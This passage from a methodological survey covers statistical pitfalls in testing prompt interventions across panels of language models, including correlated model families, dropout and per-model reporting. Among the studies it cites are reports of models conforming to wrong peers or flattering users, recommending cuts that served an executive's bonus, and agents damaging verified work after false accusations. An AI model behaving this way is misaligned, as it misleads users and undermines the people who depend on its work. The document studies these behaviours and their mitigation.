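Near these limits, even an irrelevant change can look like help or harm. Suppose that adding a sentence with no useful content reverses 2% of each model's outcomes, both where the model had kept its answer and where it had given it up. Yi, which keeps about 98% of its correct MMLU answers, would lose about 2 points and regain almost nothing, so its Resistance would fall by 1.9 points. DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, which keeps about 16%, would lose 0.3 points and regain 1.7, so its Resistance would rise by 1.4. With 10,000 questions, both changes would be highly significant, even though the sentence's content caused neither.

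Devil's Advocate produced a similar pattern on MMLU, with many declines and some large gains. Random disturbance alone cannot explain this, because it would lower the average in a panel that keeps 75% of its answers, and the average rose. Testing a placebo prompt would show how much random disturbance contributes. Reporting each model's starting score would at least let readers see which models had room to improve or decline.

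### Regression to the mean

Choosing questions by how a model answered them can also make the model look harmed when it wasn't. Resistance is measured only on questions that the model first answered correctly alone, and some of those answers were lucky guesses. On GPQA, guesses may account for as many as 90 of the average model's 158 correct answers. If all 90 were guesses and a change of wording made the model guess again, it would get about 22 of them right. Together with the 68 answers that weren't guesses, it would keep about 90 of its 158 correct answers, an apparent loss of 43% even though there were no peers and no intervention.

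This is regression to the mean. Hussain and Nielbo used the solo answers only to choose the questions, then compared two later conditions, peer pressure with and without the mitigation. Questions that a model first got right by luck lower its score in both conditions, so most of the bias cancels in the per-model change. If a study instead compared a new prompt with the same ordinary answers it had used to select the questions, nearly every model would seem to get worse.

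The same thing happens when someone picks out the worst result in a panel. If an intervention truly raised all 23 models by 3.9 points on GPQA, and each measured change had a standard error of 3.1, the lowest measured change would be about −2 points on average. On new questions, that model's expected gain would be 3.9 points, like the others'. A retest on the original questions at temperature 0 would repeat the −2, so the new test has to use questions that weren't used to select the model.

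## How many independent models a panel contains

The sign test and the cluster bootstrap both treat each model as independent evidence, but many models are related. Developers often make a new model by training an existing one further, cutting down a larger one, or teaching it to imitate another model's answers (distillation). Even models trained from scratch may have learned from much of the same text. A prompt that suits one model may suit its relatives for the same reason, so counting them separately can count the same evidence several times.

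Suppose 20 of 24 models improve. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.0015. But if the 24 models belong to six families of four, and the members of a family always respond alike, there are only six independent results, five of which are improvements, and the p-value is 0.22.

### The effective number of models

Relatives usually resemble each other only partly. Let n be the number of models, m the size of each family and ρ the correlation between the effects on two members of the same family. The panel then gives an average as precise as one from this many unrelated models:

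effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of the average effect. For n unrelated models whose effects each have variance σ², the average has variance σ² / n. If each model instead has m − 1 relatives in the panel, and its effect has covariance ρσ² with each of theirs, the variance rises to σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n. The effective number is the number of unrelated models that would give the same variance.

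If 24 models come from six families of four and the correlation within each family is ρ = 0.5, the effective number of independent models is 24 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 9.6. The table also shows how often a sign test at the 5% level would give a false positive if the effects were normally distributed around zero.

| Correlation between relatives (ρ) | Effective number | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 2% |
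| 0.5 | 9.6 | 11% |
| 1 | 6 | 22% |

A bootstrap that resamples individual models has the same problem. At ρ = 0.5, its nominal 95% interval would contain the true average only about 77% of the time. The interval would need to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 95% coverage.

Each model added to a family raises the effective number by less than the one before. With six families and ρ = 0.5, the effective number cannot exceed 6 / 0.5 = 12, however many members each family has. At the same ρ, 24 models from twelve families of two have an effective number of 16.

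### Evidence that models are related

The most direct evidence of whether two models are independent is in their weights (parameters). Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models started from separate random weights. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so shuffling them together with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. Unit 40 in one model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 40 in an unrelated model than any other unit in that layer. Further training of a model, however, tends to preserve the order of its units. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units' positions match more closely than expected by chance.

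The 21 models tested with the Llama 2 design form 210 pairs, and the test identified all 69 pairs that were related. It recognized Llemma as a descendant of Llama 2 even after further training on 750 billion tokens (short pieces of text). It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B, so models from different publishers may still be related. A second version of the test works on models with different designs but does not give exact p-values.

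These tests need access to the weights, so they can't be run on closed models. They also count two models as independent if the models started from separate weights, even if both were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's answers.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, reconstruct family trees from outputs alone, with a method from population genetics. They ask each model to continue 128 fragments of text, 32 times each, and compare the first four characters of the continuations:

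similarity = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

P₁ and P₂ are the two models' probabilities of producing a particular continuation, and the sums run over all fragments and continuations. The similarity is 1 if the models have identical probabilities and 0 if they never produce the same continuation. A standard algorithm from biology then turns the similarities into a tree.

Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the trees largely matched the known relationships. Yax and colleagues also used the similarities to predict benchmark scores. They tested each prediction on a family they had left out of the fitting, because scores can be highly correlated within a family.

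In a more recent study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether similar models make the same mistakes. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. To measure similarity, they calculated how much better a file-compression program compresses two models' answers together than separately, after adjusting for the answers' length and mix of characters. They then checked how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on ten sets of benchmarks.

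Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models whose open-ended answers differed more shared fewer wrong answers. After accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average correlation was −0.22 (interval −0.31 to −0.12). It was negative on all ten benchmarks but weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 when they used stronger measures of meaning. They argue that the number of providers or model families is little help in predicting whether models will fail together.

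Shared mistakes matter for a panel because when models fail on the same questions, the choice of questions tends to raise or lower their scores together. None of these three studies measures whether related models respond alike to an intervention. Two models could give the same wrong answers and still react differently when told to reconsider them.

### Do relatives respond alike?

Estimating ρ requires the per-model changes of several members of several families. The step-by-step prompting test by Cao and colleagues comes close, since its eight models include three from the Llama family and three from Qwen3. In Chinese, all three Llama models gained, by an average of 3.5 points, while the Qwen3 models lost an average of 1.7. Comparing the variation between and within the two families gives a ρ of about 0.8. In English, the same calculation gives a value below zero, so there is no sign that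 models from the same family respond alike. Two families are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the contrast suggests that a ρ estimated from one outcome may not apply to another.

Closely related models can respond quite differently to the same intervention. *ReBeCA* (Yan, Qu and colleagues, 2026) had four sizes of Qwen3 revise their answers to 50 competition mathematics problems over five rounds. One intervention was an instruction to emphasize clarity and organization in the second round, and another was an instruction to emphasize specificity in the fourth. The table shows the number of problems solved, with each model's change in brackets.

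| Qwen3 size (parameters) | No added instruction | Clarity in round 2 | Specificity in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| 1.7 billion | 12 | 14 (+2) | 10 (−2) |
| 4 billion | 19 | 26 (+7) | 32 (+13) |
| 8 billion | 21 | 23 (+2) | 21 (0) |
| **Average** | **13.25** | **16 (+2.75)** | **16 (+2.75)** |

The two interventions produced the same average gain. The clarity instruction helped three models and harmed none, whereas the specificity instruction's whole gain came from the 4-billion-parameter model. A change of two problems could easily be noise, but the gap between +13 and 0 is harder to attribute to chance.

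The peer-pressure study also gives some reason to doubt that models from the same publisher behave similarly. Hussain and Nielbo define a family as a publishing organization, and four organizations (Mistral, Moonshot, Qwen and Google) supplied two models each. Without any mitigation, Mistral's older model abandoned 59.0% of its correct MMLU answers for the peers' wrong one, while its newer model abandoned 16.1%. The average gap within the four pairs is 19 points, only slightly smaller than the 23-point average for all possible pairs in the panel. However, four pairs are few, and these rates don't show whether models from the same publisher respond similarly to a mitigation.

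### Remedies from linguistics

Linguists face the same difficulty, which researchers call Galton's problem, when they look for patterns across the world's languages. Related languages often share a feature because they inherited it, and neighbouring languages often share one because they borrowed it.

Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, shows how much relatedness among languages can affect a correlation. Across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds, with a correlation of 0.39 if every language counts as independent. When Jäger separated the two levels, the correlation was 0.58 between language families and −0.07 within them. Languages with more speakers than their relatives did not tend to have more sounds, so the overall pattern probably reflects geography and history. Languages that use prefixes also tend to have prepositions, and Jäger found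 this link both between families and, with a more detailed model, within them.

Jäger and Wahle (2021), in *Phylogenetic typology*, list the remedies that linguists have tried, and most of them carry over to language models.

The simplest method is to sample one language per family. The equivalent for a model panel is to count each model family once, using either a member chosen in advance or the family's average change. This would reduce the 23 models to 19 results. Reflection made only two models worse on MMLU, so at most two families could show a decline, and the p-value would be at most 0.0007. Question Distillation made four worse, which gives a p-value of at most 0.019. Anchored Reconsideration made six worse, and its p-value could be anywhere from below 0.001 to 0.17, depending on which models they were.

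Giving each family one vote discards information, and the result can depend on which model is chosen to represent the family. In the Qwen3 panel, the specificity instruction would get a vote for, a vote against or a tie, depending on the model. Linguists reduce this dependence by drawing many samples, each balanced across language families, and comparing the results.

The bootstrap can resample whole families instead of single models, so that related models enter or leave each draw together. This keeps every model's results, but the interval's reliability then depends on the number of families. With six families, the percentile interval would need to be about 44% wider to reach its nominal coverage, even if the data were normally distributed.

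Another remedy adds a family level to the random-effects model:

dᵢⱼ = μ + fⱼ + uᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The new term, fⱼ, is the deviation of family j from the overall average, and uᵢⱼ is now model i's deviation from its family. If the family deviations have variance τ_f² and the deviations within families have variance τ_w², then ρ = τ_f² / (τ_f² + τ_w²). A tester who estimates both variances can make a narrower prediction for a new member of a tested family than for a model from an untested family. The panel of 23 is poorly suited to estimating both, because 15 of its 19 families have only one member, so all the information about τ_w² comes from four pairs.

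Jäger points out that family levels treat Spanish as being as close to Greek as it is to Portuguese, and assume that relatives are equally similar in every family. A full family tree avoids both problems because the expected similarity between two languages falls as the distance between them grows. In both of his examples, the tree fitted the data better than family levels did. Output-based trees like those of Yax and colleagues could supply the distances for language models, but nobody has shown that such distances predict responses to an intervention. Trees also leave out borrowing between families, which closely resembles distillation from another company's model.

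### The population a panel represents

Even a panel of unrelated models may not resemble the models a reader cares about. Jäger and Wahle describe an argument by the linguist Elena Maslova that a feature can be common either because languages tend to develop it or because an early language that had it left many descendants. Similarly, a panel drawn at random from all published models would contain many descendants of a few popular ones. Its average would describe the models now in circulation but be a weaker guide to how the next independently built model will behave.

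The 23 models in the peer-pressure study come from 19 publishers, four of which contributed two models each. If ρ is 0.5 within these pairs, the effective number of models is 19.6, and if ρ is 1, it is 17.1. Resampling publishers instead of models would therefore widen the study's intervals by only about 8% at ρ = 0.5. These figures assume that models from different publishers are unrelated, but shared data and distillation could make them related.

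With the same ρ, the four Qwen3 models would have an effective number of 1.6 as a sample of language models in general, and adding more Qwen3 sizes could not raise it above 2. The four sizes are a reasonable panel for a question about Qwen3 itself, because the family's shared response is then part of the answer. Yan and colleagues limit their conclusions to Qwen3.

Both panels consist of small and mid-sized open-weight models, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest closed models. For the mitigations that require an immediate answer, Hussain and Nielbo also switched off any built-in thinking mode, which users of the strongest models often leave on.

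On MMLU, more accurate models in the panel conformed less (a correlation of −0.64), while the number of parameters a model uses at a time was almost uncorrelated with conformity (+0.01). If the link with accuracy continues beyond the panel, the strongest models would abandon fewer correct answers and have less to gain from a mitigation. But the panel cannot show whether the link continues, or whether a mitigation would then do harm. Testing closed models directly, as Pulipaka and colleagues did with their anti-flattery prompt, is more informative.

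### Models that drop out

A panel can also change during a study. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models from eight companies how much a fictional firm should invest. The chief executive would receive a bonus if short-term income reached a target, and cutting the investment would help reach it. When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1% of the budget on average, compared with 4.3% for models that reported to an outside auditor. So and Imas chose the eight after pilot tests, to include models they expected to be more and less responsive, and they state that the panel is not a random sample.

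They then added a sentence to the prompt, such as a request to disclose conflicts of interest, and tested six of the eight models in April 2026 with the bonus at stake. To measure the bonus's influence, they also needed results with the bonus already secure, which they collected in July. By then, two of the six models were no longer available, so they could compare only four.

The two lost models, Grok 3 Mini and ERNIE 4.5, were among the five that had responded most clearly to the bonus in the main experiment. In the remaining four, the disclosure request reduced the bonus's influence by an estimated 25%, but the 90% interval ran from a 42% increase to a 67% reduction. The loss also weakens the sign test, which gives a p-value of 0.031 if six out of six models improve but 0.125 if four out of four do.

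Researchers can show how much missing models matter by assigning them each possible result in turn. If four models improve and two are missing, the full split could range from 6–0 (p = 0.031) to 4–2 (p = 0.69). Researchers can avoid losing some models by running every condition at the same time, or by using open-weight models and keeping copies.

Removing a model because of its result is more serious. In a separate experiment, So and Imas stated how much future value the firm would lose by cutting its research. They left DeepSeek R1 out of the main analysis because it responded in the opposite direction to the one they expected. Without it, the extra effect of reporting to the chief executive was 7.8 points across six models. With it, the effect was 4.2 points across seven, which implies an effect of roughly −17 points for DeepSeek. They disclose the reason for the exclusion and report both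 figures, so readers can see that removing one model nearly doubled the average and hid the panel's clearest reversal.

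## What a count leaves out, and how studies report it

Suppose researchers try two interventions, X and Y, on the same 20 models. X raises accuracy by 3 points in 19 models and lowers it by 40 points in the other. Y raises it by 3 points in 12 models and lowers it by half a point in the other eight.

| Intervention | Improved | Worse | Sign test p | Average change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
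| X | 19 | 1 | 0.00004 | +0.85 | −40 |
| Y | 12 | 8 | 0.50 | +1.6 | −0.5 |

X does better by count, but Y has the better average. X would also have the better average if its one loss were smaller than 25 points. Counting changes of less than 1 point as ties would remove Y's eight losses, but X's 40-point loss would still count the same as a 2-point loss.

The better choice depends on the deployer. A cautious one, such as a company whose software connects to whatever model each customer prefers, would choose Y. The company can't test every model in advance, and no tested model lost more than half a point with Y.

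A vendor of one model would probably choose X. If its model resembles the panel, it has a 95% chance of gaining 3 points with X and a 60% chance with Y. The vendor can also test its model first and drop X if the model is the exception.

For a standard-setter, the choice between X and Y depends on whether the rule allows exemptions. If every model must use the intervention, Y has the higher average gain and does no serious harm. If the rule exempts models that get worse in testing, the average gain is 2.85 points with X and 1.8 with Y.

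A small panel can also miss a rare, severe harm. If an intervention badly damages 5% of models, a random panel of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them, and a panel of eight has a 66% chance. When none of n independent models gets worse, the share of similar models that would get worse has a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Reflection made none of the 23 models worse on SimpleQA, which gives an upper limit of 12%.

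### A gain on one outcome and a cost on another

Reflection made only two of the 23 models worse on MMLU, but that count covers Resistance alone. Hussain and Nielbo also measured Receptivity, which is how readily a model accepts corrections from peers that are right. The table shows the average changes on the matched MMLU questions.

| Mitigation | Resistance | Receptivity | Receptivity lost per point of Resistance gained |
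|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | 2.5 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | 1.1 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | 2.1 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | 1.9 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | 2.2 |
| Reasoning-first | +2.6 | +2.2 | none lost |

The last column can be used to calculate a break-even point for cases in which a model disagrees with four unanimous peers and one side is right. For every 100 such cases in which the model is right, Reflection saves about 8 correct answers. For every 100 in which the peers are right, it blocks about 15 corrections. Reflection therefore raises accuracy only if the model is right in at least two thirds of these disagreements, a condition that a model facing four competent peers may not often meet. Question Distillation's break-even point is only 53%, although it made twice as many models worse on Resistance. On SimpleQA,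 where Reflection gained 10.0 points of Resistance and lost 8.0 of Receptivity, its break-even point is 44%.

These are averages, so Hussain and Nielbo checked whether the same trade-off appears within individual models. For each model, they plotted Resistance against Receptivity under six conditions (no mitigation and the five mitigations that require an immediate answer) and fitted a line. The line slopes downwards in 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and in all 23 on GPQA and SimpleQA, so within almost every model, methods that protect more correct answers also tend to block more corrections. A downward slope doesn't mean that every method lowered Receptivity in that model.

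Hussain and Nielbo attribute the trade-off to right and wrong peers looking the same in the prompt. An instruction can make a model trust its own answer more, but it can't limit that effect to cases where the peers are wrong. Hussain and Nielbo wrote Anchored Reconsideration specifically to avoid the trade-off, and it performed no better than the others.

Reasoning-first can give the model new evidence, because working through a problem sometimes produces the answer independently of the peers. In the 20 MMLU subjects where answers can usually be derived, such as mathematics and physics, it raised Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6. In the 37 subjects that depend on recall, it changed neither by much. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, which weakens the result, although a rater who knew only their written rule classified 56 of the 57 the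 same way. The interval for the Receptivity gain is also wide, from +0.4 to +19.2. If the models' changes were roughly normally distributed, about a third would be below zero, partly because each model had few such questions. Even this method may not improve both outcomes in most models.

### Counting models on both outcomes together

Separate counts for two outcomes don't show how many models improved on both. If an intervention improves a of n models on one outcome and b on the other, the number that improved on both is at least a + b − n (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. For example, if it improves 12 of 20 models on each outcome, between 4 and 12 models improved on both. Most models improved on each outcome, but possibly only a minority improved on both.

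Hussain and Nielbo's published counts cover only Resistance, so readers can only estimate the overlap with Receptivity. For Reflection on MMLU, the interval for the change in Receptivity runs from −19.1 to −11.6, which implies a standard deviation of about 9 points across models. If the changes were normally distributed, only one of the 23 models would be above zero. Since 21 models did not get worse on Resistance, about 20 of them probably kept at least as many correct answers but accepted fewer corrections. A table of joint results for Reflection would therefore put nearly every model in the same cell, and that combination of results is not a clear improvement.

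When every model improves on one outcome and declines on another, the same models must account for both changes. This happened with the anti-flattery prompt, which made all eight assistants less sycophantic but also lowered each one's score for acknowledging what users had shared. Pulipaka and colleagues scored the two outcomes separately because an assistant that stops giving in to users can become cold and dismissive, which a test of sycophancy alone would miss.

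Someone who knows how much each outcome matters can weight each model's two changes, combine them into one number, and count how many models have a positive or negative result. In the peer-pressure study, the weights could be how often peers are wrong and how often they are right in the intended use. Different users will have different weights, so a general report should give the joint counts and let users apply their own.

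### Finding side effects that nobody thought to measure

Joint counts require researchers to know which second outcome to measure. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a way to search for unknown ones by comparing a model before and after an intervention:

1. Sort a large collection of prompts into groups by topic and have both versions of the model answer them.
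2. Show another language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group and ask it to describe how the two versions differ.
3. Give a judge model that description and a new answer without revealing which version wrote it. The judge scores how well the answer fits the description of each version.
4. Keep the description only if the scores separate the two versions on prompts that played no part in writing it. A correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.
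5. Summarize the themes that recur in the surviving descriptions.

To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and ran the search four times for each. Every run produced at least one description that matched the persona, even though they counted only prompts about other topics.

They then applied the method to three real interventions, each on one model. Rewriting ten facts stored in Llama 3 8B barely changed its answers on a standard yes-or-no personality test. But its longer answers drifted towards Albania, Belarus and the USSR, apparently because of the edits, one of which concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. The edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception. Training Llama 3.1 8B on another model's reasoning made it reason step by step, as intended, but also reject harmful positions more consistently.

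Training Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter had much weaker side effects. None of the 135 descriptions from the personality prompts survived. An average of 10 out of 50 descriptions survived from prompts that asked the model to complete sentences about people and other subjects, and these described vaguer and less accurate answers. The researchers would have missed this side effect if they had used only the personality prompts.

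The method depends heavily on the prompts, and it can miss rare failures because it compares typical answers. A description that passes the blind test may also combine several differences, not all of them accurate. To count how many models show a difference, researchers would have to take the description from one model and repeat the blind test on the rest of the panel. Writing and testing each description costs about $0.09, so money would rarely be an obstacle.

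### What readers can work out from a report

Studies differ greatly in how much they report about individual models, and an average alone gives readers the least information. One table in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) averages each mitigation's effect over three models and two datasets, and rewriting the user's message in the third person ranks as the weakest method. The paper's model-by-model results explain why. On MMLU, the rewrite reduced sycophancy by 11.3 points in a Qwen model but increased it by 13.5 in a Llama model. The single best mitigation reduced sycophancy by at least 16 points in all three models.

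Some studies describe the split between models only in words. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested a plain instruction not to be sycophantic and reports that it helped somewhat in "certain models" and increased sycophancy in others. This description warns readers about offsetting effects, but they need numbers to know whether the exceptions are common.

An interval around the average doesn't reveal opposite effects either. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had two models take over tasks in which another model had already made a mistake. In 47 cases, they scored only parts of the task that the mistake had not affected. Adding a truthful note about the mistake changed the score by −1.4 points on average, with an interval of −6.7 to +3.2, which looks like no effect. But the note lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score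 by 10.6 points and raised GPT-5.5's by 7.8, and both models' intervals exclude zero.

A study can name the exceptions in a few words. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of how models translate when a prompt redefines a word, repeating the rule lowered the measured response rate by 3.8 points overall. The rate fell in seven models and rose slightly in two, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Readers can calculate that a 7 to 2 split could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Weakening the rule's wording lowered the rate by 19.0 points overall, and the rate fell in all nine models (p = 0.004).

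Counts of improved, tied and worse results are more informative than a count of losses alone, as long as it is clear what they count. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked four models to rerun machine-learning experiments from 36 published papers. The models started either from the papers' original code or from a repaired package with setup scripts and a guide. The table shows how many papers each model reproduced more successfully with the package than with the original code, and how many it reproduced less successfully.

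| Model | Average gain (points) | Papers improved | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +19.8 | 25 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.5 | 23 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +6.7 | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +20.7 | 25 | 5 | 6 |

These counts measure consistency across papers within one model. Across models, the result is four out of four, but four models are too few for a sign test to reach significance. For Opus 5, the 16 to 5 split gives a p-value of 0.03 without the ties, but dividing them equally, as Demšar recommends, gives 0.09.

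Wang and colleagues also report changes on individual tasks. Across the four models, 813 failures became successes and 136 successes became failures. Two papers account for 64 of the 136 new failures, so the search for a cause can start with them.

A full table by model lets readers make these calculations themselves. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, accused software agents of errors in correct work and measured how much of that work the agents then damaged. They tested three remedies. An evidence rule was an instruction to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. An action gate blocked destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed again. A live-signal gate did the same, but only after the agent showed signs of wrongly accepting blame or ignoring evidence.

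They tested two models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its sessions). The table shows the average percentage of follow-up checks that failed because of the agent's changes, so lower is better.

| Model and harness | No remedy | Evidence rule | Action gate | Live-signal gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Code | 39.5 | 11.0 | 7.8 | **4.7** |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, OpenCode | 42.5 | 15.8 | **10.8** | 22.2 |
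| GPT-5.6-Sol, Codex | 40.7 | 29.8 | 12.9 | **6.9** |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Hermes | 39.9 | 9.5 | 13.2 | **6.1** |
| MiniMax-M3, Claude Code | 32.4 | **3.3** | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| MiniMax-M3, OpenCode | 27.3 | **5.0** | 14.3 | 7.9 |
| MiniMax-M3, Codex | 29.1 | 9.2 | **5.3** | 5.9 |
| MiniMax-M3, Hermes | 23.6 | 7.5 | **3.6** | 11.9 |
| **All runs** | 34.4 | 11.4 | 9.6 | **8.9** |

Every remedy reduced damage in all eight combinations. The live-signal gate had the best overall result but was best in only three combinations. With GPT-5.6-Sol in OpenCode, it left twice as much damage as the action gate, and with about 350 runs in each cell, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Someone who used that combination and read only the overall result would choose the wrong remedy. The eight combinations also included only two models, so a reduction in all eight is not evidence from eight models.

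Even this table leaves out an important outcome, whether the remedies also stop agents from fixing real mistakes. All the accusations were false, so a gate that blocked every correction would get a perfect score. Mao and colleagues suggest adding justified accusations to the test.

Researchers can also claim less than the average seems to allow. In another experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether an agent's history reported that a database change had succeeded and whether the change had actually happened. A report of success reduced task completion by 17 points when the change was missing and raised it by 10 when it was present. The 27-point difference between these effects, called the interaction, was positive in both models but about 24 points larger in GPT-5.5 than in Claude Sonnet 5. Because the models also had different baseline success rates, the researchers "claim only that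 both interactions are positive".

In the extended test of eight models, the estimate was positive for all eight, and its 95% interval excluded zero for seven. It is easier to show that an effect has the same direction across models than to establish its typical size, but someone deciding whether the effect is worth acting on also needs to know the size.

The next table compares what readers can recover from each format.

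| What the report gives | Number helped and harmed | Worst loss | Spread across models | Result for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | No | No | No | No |
| Average with an interval across models | Rough estimate | No | Rough estimate | No |
| Improved, tied and worse counts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Average with named exceptions | Yes | Only if stated | No | Direction only |
| Shared direction | Yes, if it covers every model | No | No | Direction only |
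| Full table by model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with standard errors | Yes |

Joint counts require a full table for both outcomes or a separate count of the combinations. Hussain and Nielbo recommend reporting Resistance and Receptivity together for any mitigation of this kind.

### A specimen report

All the numbers in this example are invented. The intervention is a sentence telling an assistant to check the facts before changing its answer. The main outcome is how often the assistant keeps a correct answer when a user wrongly objects. The second outcome is how often it corrects a wrong answer when a user rightly objects. The table shows each model's change in points.

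| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps correct answers | +7 | +7 | +6 | +6 | +5 | +4 | +4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | −1 | −8 |
| Accepts right corrections | −9 | −6 | −5 | −1 | −4 | −3 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | −2 |

| Item | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Panel | 12 models from 12 developers, chosen before testing; none dropped out |
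| Comparison | The same prompt with a neutral sentence of equal length |
| Precision | 700 questions per model for each outcome; standard error of each change about 1.5 points |
| Margin | 2 points, set before testing |
| Average change, main outcome | +3.0 points (95% interval +0.3 to +5.7) |
| Direction | 10 improved, 0 tied, 2 worse (sign test p = 0.04) |
| Counts using the margin | 9 gained at least 2 points, 2 changed by less, 1 lost at least 2 |
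| Worst model | L: −8 points (−10.9 to −5.1); −7 when retested on new questions |
| Spread of true effects | τ = 4.0 points; prediction interval for a new model −6.1 to +12.1 |
| Without model L | Average +4.0 points; τ = 2.1 |
| Average change, second outcome | −2.5 points (−4.5 to −0.5) |
| Counts for the second outcome | 1 gained at least 2 points, 4 changed by less, 7 lost at least 2 |
| Both outcomes together | 4 gained on the main outcome at no cost to the second; 5 gained on the main outcome but lost on the second; 1 gained only on the second; 2 gained on neither and lost on at least one |

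A fair summary would be that the instruction helped nine of the 12 models keep correct answers, but five of those nine became less willing to accept valid corrections, and one other model became much easier to talk out of a correct answer.
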